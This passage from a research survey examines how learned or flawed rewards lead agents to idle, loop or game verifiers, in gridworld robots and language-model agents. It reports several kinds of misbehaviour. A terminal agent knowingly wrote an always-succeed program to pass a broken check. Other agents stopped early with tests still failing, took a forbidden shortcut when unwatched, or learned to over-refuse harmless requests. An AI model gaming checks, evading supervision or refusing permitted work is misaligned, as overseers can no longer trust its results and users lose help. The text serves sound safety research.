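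A bounded residual cannot correct every error in the prior. In these experiments the residual stays between −1 and 1, while the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the prior scores parking at 3 and a useful move at 0.5, the largest possible correction changes the scores to 2 and 1.5, so parking still scores higher per step.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also adds a learned correction to an existing reward but controls more closely where the correction applies. Its training objective has three parts. The first fits people's preferences. The second keeps the correction near zero on pairs of clips that the old reward already ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that the old reward ranks incorrectly, and keeps the correction near zero on the preferred clip, so training fixes the order mainly by lowering the other clip's score.

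This should work for a parked cart. If people prefer a moving cart, the model could either raise the reward for the cells the cart crosses or lower the reward for parking. Raising the reward for those cells could lead the cart to circle through them in a small loop to collect more reward, whereas lowering the reward for parking removes the reason to stop. The method gradually weakens the two restrictions during training, in case the old reward is less reliable than assumed.

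### A penalty for known exploits

A designer who knows how agents cheat can penalise the cheating directly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* uses a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, a bin and a simple sensor that counts the cells with no visible dirt. The robot should carry the dirt to the bin, but it can also hide the dirt under a rug. Picking up a patch or covering it raises the count by 1.

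The repair keeps this flawed count in the reward but adds a penalty of 2 for each patch the robot covers and another penalty of 2 if it is still holding dirt when the episode ends. The robot trained without the penalties covered two patches and delivered none, while the one trained with them covered none and delivered two.

The paper claims that the penalised robot no longer abandoned dirt, but its figures contradict this. The sensor's count rose by 3 and the robot delivered two patches, so it must have been holding a third at the end. Discounting may have contributed, because with γ at 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps after a pickup is outweighed by the pickup's reward of 1. Episodes lasted 40 steps, so the robot could still gain net reward from dirt it picked up and never delivered.

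The penalties come with an exact equation. Each patch that the robot removes from the sensor's view ends up delivered, covered or still in its grip, so

rise in sensor count = deliveries + exploits.

If a designer limits the robot to K exploits, deliveries can fall short of the rise in the sensor count by at most K. This guarantee does not prevent immobility. A robot that never moves satisfies even the strictest limit on exploits, because every term in the equation is zero.

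The penalties can encourage inaction. Near the end of an episode, a robot that picks up dirt it cannot deliver loses more reward than it gains, while a robot that does nothing scores 0. Part of the remedy was a set of 20 demonstration episodes, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot.

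The experiment used a single fixed layout, and the paper does not claim that the repair transfers to other layouts. The equation also depends on the robot carrying only one patch at a time and on every exploit being known in advance.

### Patches for states that score too highly

If only some states score too highly, the designer can lower their rewards and leave the rest alone. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with the hypothetical case of a walking robot whose reward model, fitted to demonstrations, also rewards an unusual stationary pose. Their method keeps the reward model fixed and subtracts a suppression term S(s):

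patched reward = r₀(s) − λS(s), limited to the range from 0 to a set maximum.

An automatic search looks for states with a high learned reward, and a separate verifier checks which of them should score less. The system then lowers the reward around each confirmed state with a bell-shaped patch, which has 61 per cent of its full effect at one bandwidth from the centre. The system measures distance in the reward model's compressed description of states, so a patch also covers similar states. Before adding a patch, the system tests whether any demonstrated state would lose reward, and narrows or rejects the patch if so.

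On the board, a patch could work even if it left some of the reward for parking. In the earlier example, the cart stops short only if a cell scores more than 0.039 per step, so a patch that lowers the cell's score from 0.05 to 0.03 is enough. However, the cart may then park in another overrated cell, and the patched reward can't penalise standing still because it never falls below zero.

The main experiment's verifier flags a state if any of its coordinates, such as a joint angle or speed, lies outside the range in the demonstrations. It could easily miss a stationary pose. If the demonstrated robots started from rest, zero speed is within range, so a motionless robot with ordinary joint angles would pass.

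Malomgré and Simoens tested the patches on five simulated movement tasks, adding the patched reward to each task's own reward. Average scores rose in four tasks, most clearly for a four-legged robot called Ant, whose average over five runs rose from 3,974 to 4,816. But they had selected the best-performing type of patch for each task. In a separate comparison on Ant, patches at all five levels of strictness scored slightly below the unpatched model.

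Too many patches can also take away what the agent needs to learn. In Swimmer, one strict setting reduced the score from 342 to 36, below the 78 of an agent trained without a learned reward. Malomgré and Simoens attribute this to patching too many states near the edge of the demonstrated range.

The clearest case of immobility came from a method they used for comparison. In another Ant task, the robot earned reward for passing checkpoints, and the researchers set limits on its speed, tilt and hip movement. They either built patches from these rules or checked the rules at every step and reduced the learned reward for violations:

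| Method | Steps that broke a rule | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.4% | 2.89 |
| Patches | 80.2% | 5.22 |
| Check at every step, strict | 1.9% | 0.20 |
| Check at every step, gradual | 1.6% | 1.72 |

With the strict check, the robot barely moved. Judged only by its violation rate, it would look like one of the best, but a movement filter would probably reject it. The patches preserved movement but left most of the violations. These results are preliminary because most runs stopped about halfway through the planned training.

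In a further experiment, groups of eight simulated robots walked through narrow corridors. The robots could halt, which they needed to do to keep their distance in a queue. When the researchers enforced a keep-right rule strongly enough for 96 per cent compliance, no training run reached 50 per cent success. The researchers do not report how often the robots halted, so halting is only one possible explanation for the low success rates. Crowding also pushed some robots against the walls, but this was not self-blocking, because nothing suggests that the robots gained reward from it.

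### Measuring the distance between reward functions

In test environments where the intended reward is known, a designer can check, without training an agent, whether a repair has moved the reward model closer to that reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance for this purpose, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

EPIC first removes differences that come from potential shaping, which means adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Such a term does not change which policies are optimal. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which builds EPIC into its training objective, writes the adjusted reward as

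C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for randomly sampled states and actions, and E is the average over them. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over many sampled transitions. The distance is

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2,

which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the distance between a learned reward and the true reward limits how much return a policy can lose by being optimal for the learned one. In its experiments, this distance predicted the returns of trained policies, even in new environments. Gleave (2022) likewise reports in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* that rewards a short distance apart lead to policies with similar returns.

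A reward model with a small EPIC distance from the intended reward can still make an agent stop moving. Suppose a board has 50 cells, all equally likely in the sample, and the intended reward is 1 for entering the exit and 0 otherwise. One reward model is correct except that it gives 0.05 for every step in a wall cell six moves from the exit. Its EPIC distance is 0.025, but with γ at 0.95 a cart in that cell never leaves. Another model wrongly deducts 0.5 for entering a cell that the cart can avoid without a detour. Its distance is 0.23, nine times as large, but the cart still drives straight to the exit. EPIC compares rewards one transition at a time, so it gives little weight to a small erroneous reward that an agent can collect repeatedly.

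Adding a constant to every step's reward also leaves the EPIC distance unchanged. A reward model that is perfect except for an extra 0.1 per step therefore has a distance of 0 from the true reward, even though such a constant can make a cart idle until the step limit, as shown earlier.

Another problem is that random sampling produces many impossible transitions. On an eight-by-eight board, a cart can reach at most 5 of the 64 cells in one step, counting its own, so over 90 per cent of random pairings are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that these transitions make EPIC evaluate learned rewards outside their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses comparisons in which the available data cover few transitions.

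Without a known reward, a designer can still use EPIC to find nearly identical candidates. If two of them also have similar zero points, training an agent on one may be enough. The EPIC distance does not show which group of candidates is closer to what people want.

### What each method needs

The requirements below are for practical use, where the designer has no program that knows the true reward.

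| Method | Human time | Known reward | Simulator or model of the environment | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback during training | Comparisons throughout training | None | None beyond the training environment | Reward model and agent, repeatedly |
| ReQueST | Labels before the agent is used | None | A model that can generate behaviour | Reward model after each round |
| Residual reward model | Comparisons throughout training | A rough prior | None beyond the training environment | Correction and agent |
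| Penalty for known exploits | Finding the exploits and supplying demonstrations | The flawed reward and a way to detect exploits | None beyond the training environment | Agent |
| Suppression patches | None with an automatic verifier, more with human review | None | None to build the patches | Agent only |
| EPIC distance | None | A reference reward | None, but a sample of states and actions | None |

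## Do language-model agents also learn to do nothing?

A language model that writes code or answers customers has no position to stay in, but it can still learn to produce output that ignores the task if that output earns reward. A language-model agent repeatedly writes a command or calls a tool and reads the result, until it declares the task done or runs out of turns. A program called a verifier then usually checks the outcome and sets the reward, so most of the evidence concerns rewards that programs calculate, not reward models fitted to human judgements.

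### What stands in for immobility

Several kinds of trivial output resemble the cart's behaviour on the board:

| The cart | The language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Pushes against the edge at every step | Submits nothing, gives the same answer to every question or refuses every request |
| Alternates between two cells | Repeats nearly the same command and gets nearly the same result |
| Drives onto the nearest hazard | Declares the task done after passing only some of the tests |

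Self-blocking has no clear counterpart. An agent could in principle delete a tool it needs, but none of the cases below involves this.

An agent can earn more reward by always giving the same answer than by trying to judge each case. Suppose 60 of 100 customers are due a refund. An agent that refunds everyone is right 60 times, while one that reads each order but misjudges half of them is right 50 times. Training favours refunding everyone until the agent that reads the orders is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

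### A program that only exits

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, trained language models to operate a computer by typing commands in a terminal. One task gave the agent a program meant to check whether a software version meets a condition, such as being at least 1.0.0. The agent had to work out how the program behaved and write a replacement.

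Programs signal success by exiting with code 0. The supplied program was broken and exited with code 0 for every comparison the agent tried, including whether version 0.9.0 is at least 1.0.0. The agent noticed the bug and wrote a replacement that ignored its input and always exited with code 0. The verifier compared the replacement only with the broken program, so the agent received full reward.

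Under this verifier, a correct replacement would probably have earned less reward than the trivial program, because it would have disagreed with the broken program on every false comparison. The trivial program was therefore the better policy under the reward, just as staying parked in a cell is the better policy when a reward model overrates that cell.

### Training on unfiltered tasks

The broken program came from TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 generated tasks. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to review each task's instructions, files and verifier. It classified only 36 per cent of the tasks as clean, and 40 per cent as having verifiers that could pass unfinished work. The researchers also removed tasks that GPT-5.4 could not solve in two attempts, which left about 3,500.

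They trained a model with eight billion parameters on these tasks and compared it with one trained on 3,500 tasks drawn at random from the collection. The table gives average scores out of 100 over three seeds on four sets of test tasks:

| Training | Terminal-Bench-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench-Pro | TerminalWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
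| Random tasks | 18.6 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 17.7 |
| Filtered tasks | 21.8 | 9.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 |

Training on the random tasks still produced three-quarters of the improvement, so the flawed verifiers only partly reduced the benefit of training. The 1.7-point gap is modest compared with the standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.2 between seeds. It also reflects every kind of defect and the removal of very hard tasks, so it does not isolate the harm done by rewards for doing nothing.

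The model trained on filtered tasks was also penalized for repetition, and Yao and colleagues do not say whether the comparison model was too. Like a rule against small loops, the penalty applies to any turn whose command and result both have a similarity above 0.8 with those of an earlier turn. Similarity is the number of distinct words or symbols that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Adding the penalty reduced repetition and raised the average score. A reward for checking the work before finishing increased checking but did not raise the score.

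In a larger comparison, the researchers trained four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the filtered tasks. The improvement from training was on average 106 per cent larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite, and 30 per cent larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, than with the full collection. However, the results for the full collection came from an earlier paper, whose training setup differed in some details.

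The filter probably left many flawed tasks in place. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled 120 of the tasks without access to GPT-5.4's labels. It labeled 94 of the 105 rejected tasks as defective, but also 9 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had labeled clean.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests how agents learn to stop too soon. Half the reward was the share of tests passed, and the other half was a bonus for passing all of them. An agent that passed eight of ten tests and declared the task done received 0.4, whereas a reward only for complete success would have given it nothing. After initial training on a narrow range of examples, training with this reward raised the model's scores on similar tasks but lowered them on the outside tests, and its responses became shorter. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to early stopping. Starting from more varied examples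 removed the decline. The tasks came from another collection, and GPT-5.4 classified only 10 per cent of that collection as clean, so weak verifiers may also have contributed.

### Checking that inaction pays nothing

Designers can catch some of these faults before training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two checks on every terminal task used to train the company's model. A script that takes no action must receive a reward of 0, and a script that replays the known solution must receive 1:

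R(no action) = 0 and R(known solution) = 1.

Both results must hold in all five attempts. The first check finds verifiers that reward an untouched starting state, and the second finds verifiers that reject correct work.

*Anchor* (2026) reports the same two checks for 300 tasks in business software. On every task, the known solution earned full reward and inaction earned zero. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes an audit that ran an idle policy, a default policy and a solver twice each in ten environments from each of eight families. Its admission rule requires the default policy's score to fall within a range set for each family, rather than at zero, which suits tasks whose scores have no natural zero.

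Both the no-action check and a movement filter reject rewards that favor doing nothing. A movement filter tests the policy that training finds, but the no-action check tests only one policy that the designer chose in advance, so a task can pass the check and still reward a constant answer, a refusal or a one-line program.

The broken version checker shows how the two checks differ. An agent that took no action would have left no replacement program, so the verifier would presumably have given no reward and the task would have passed the no-action check. Replaying the known solution would expose the fault if that solution was a correct version checker, because it would disagree with the broken program. If the task's author had derived the solution from the broken program, the task would pass both checks.

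In *Anchor*, agents choose suppliers and can edit the price on a purchase order, so a poorly designed verifier might reward an agent for typing in a low price. Testing the verifier on inaction and on the known solution would not reveal this flaw. *Anchor*'s verifier therefore recalculates spending from the suppliers' own offers.

The no-action check takes little compute because it only requires starting the task and running its verifier. Yao and colleagues' main training run took about 60 hours on a server with eight graphics processors, so training a separate agent on each of 3,500 tasks would be impractical.

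Designers can extend the check to other trivial policies. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of test tasks based on Indian office work, uses three scripted agents that read nothing. One submits an empty response, one always refuses and one always gives the most common answer. None should solve more than 25 per cent of the tasks. On 50 payment tasks, the first two solved none and the third solved two. The third also solved 13 per cent of 76 customer-support tasks.

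A constant answer will be right on some tasks by chance, so it needs to be tested over many tasks. Reflection AI also removes mathematics and science questions that are easy to guess, including yes/no questions and those whose answer is unusually common in the collection, such as 0, 1 or π. It warns that these questions can teach a model to guess instead of deriving the answer.

A verifier can pass these tests and still be lenient. In *Navital Gym*'s public set of tax tasks, a scripted agent that read everything but made two careless mistakes scored 80 per cent.

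Reflection AI therefore also searches for worse policies. It gives an agent a list of known ways to cheat, tells it to earn full reward with an inadequate solution, and discards every task on which the agent succeeds. This is a closer test of what training might produce, but training can still produce policies the search missed. The company also removed tasks when new forms of cheating appeared during training.

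*VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, instead sets a minimum of activity for each training run. A run counts only if the agent submits an answer in time and makes at least one successful tool call. Other runs have no effect on the update, so the agent does not learn to imitate them, but it is not penalised for them either. The minimum is also so low that an agent could meet it by opening one file and giving a constant answer.

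### Easy questions and easy agreement

A model that sets its own tasks can make them trivial. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) tried to teach language models to recognise which tasks they can do. The model invents a task, then judges eight times whether it could complete the task. The reward is the share of judgements that match the majority. If six of the eight judgements are "feasible", the reward is 0.75.

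This reward measures agreement, not accuracy. A text-only model will always agree that it can't produce a video, so it can earn full reward by inventing tasks it clearly can't do. Kale and Dhami noticed that their models had begun to produce tasks that were too simple or too complex, and added three filters. These remove tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, tasks containing words such as "image" or "video", and text to which the original model assigns very low probability.

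The filters check the invented tasks, but the model's feasibility judgements can also become trivial. If a model judged every task feasible, its judgements would always agree and it would earn the maximum reward, whatever tasks it invented.

One model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 33.6 to 43.0 per cent on a test of whether its later judgements matched its original claims about its own tasks. The "28%" gain in the paper's abstract is relative to the starting score. A model could also raise this score by inventing easier tasks, so an outside test is more informative. On 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, Llama's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 56.1 to 63.1 per cent, and the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, improved from 62.2 to 68.3 per cent.

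A program that labelled all 1,000 questions unanswerable would have 50 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall. If F1 is calculated for that label alone, as is common, the program would score 66.7 per cent. That would be higher than the trained Llama model's score and almost as high as the trained Qwen model's.

### Refusing as a safe answer

Refusal is the form of inaction most closely tied to learned rewards. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that crowdworkers had favoured evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant trained on those judgements often refused to answer controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation.

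Suppose a reward model always gives a refusal 0.6, and gives a helpful answer 1 if it classifies the answer as harmless and −1 if it classifies it as harmful. If the chance of a harmful classification is q, the average reward for a helpful answer is 1 − 2q. Refusing gets a higher average reward when q exceeds 0.2, so the language model learns to refuse many requests that are probably harmless.

Developers now often test models on both harmful and harmless requests. A model that refused everything would handle every harmful request safely but fail every harmless one. Reflection AI reports that its 2026 model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones, which leaves an over-refusal rate of 18.5 per cent. These figures are averages over categories of harm, so the harmless requests are probably closer to harmful ones than everyday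 requests are. The test does not measure how much of the refusal came from a learned reward.

### The gridworlds revisited

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small test worlds from 2017, so that language models could play them as text. The boards are much like the cart's. The model sees the grid and chooses up, down, left or right, with no "stay" action. It receives no description of the goal or the rewards.

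In five of the nine worlds, the observed reward, which the agent can collect, differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without further training, over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps each. The results for two of them were:

| World and temptation | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
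|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor: take a forbidden short cut when unwatched | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering: make dry plants look watered | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Sokoban: push a box where it cannot be recovered | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Boat Race: collect reward without completing laps | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility: avoid being switched off | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

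The other two models were GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct. The two rewards are identical in the remaining four worlds. All four models nearly solved two of these worlds but did badly in a third, where the hazards change position.

In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto a rewarded tile and back, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Overall, it collected much less observed reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove proper laps. The flawed reward does not explain GPT-5-mini's result, because doing the task yielded more observed reward.

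A high hidden reward can also be accidental. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked onto the tile that switches the agent off because it mistook the tile for an object to collect, so its high score doesn't show that it accepted being shut down.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in four of the worlds. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the models did badly on both rewards. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned the back-and-forth loop, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. The largest model's runs in these two worlds ended before training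 had fully settled.

In Island Navigation, the agent should reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. Each step loses 1 point, and entering the water ends the episode. Smaller models mistook the water for the goal, and entering it at once lost fewer points than wandering, so GRPO reinforced entering the water. One run of the largest model found the goal and scored about 45, which shows that entering the water was never the best policy. This was a training failure, like that of the simulated car that left the road.

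In the fourth world, where hazards move, training worked well. Elsewhere the researchers tried several remedies:

- Larger models kept the same faults, apart from the single successful run in Island Navigation.
- A version of the algorithm that compares individual steps as well as whole episodes changed nothing in the two worlds where they tested it.
- Instructions to explore delayed the short cut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
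- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for randomness had no effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. This explanation fits Island Navigation, where a higher-reward policy existed. It is less convincing in Absent Supervisor, because the shortcut gives more reward when the supervisor is absent, and an agent that had explored every route would still take it. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's nearly perfect laps received an observed reward of about 24, hardly more than the 22 from the loop. They estimate a maximum of about 50, but none of their agents came close to it. None of the remedies changed the reward, so they could not remove an incentive that the reward created.

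Telling an untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, that the goal was to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. That was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without the instruction.

### Where the comparison with a parked robot fails

A parked cart collects a small reward at every step. A terminal task usually gives one reward, at the end, so an agent gains nothing by waiting. A trivial output earns that reward only if it satisfies the verifier. The staying condition, which depends on the discount factor, applies to language-model agents only when they earn rewards step by step, as in the gridworlds.

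Measuring an agent's activity is also a poor substitute for measuring movement. The agent that wrote the exit-only program first spent several turns testing the original, so requiring a minimum number of commands would not have excluded it. That requirement might also exclude an agent whose task needed only a one-line correction. A closer equivalent would be to test whether the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters. The exit-only program would fail this test, as would an agent that refunds everyone, but an agent that answered at random would pass.

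An agent's text gives designers a kind of evidence that a robot's recorded positions lack. The agent in the terminal, for example, wrote that the supplied program "appears to have a bug" before it copied the bug.
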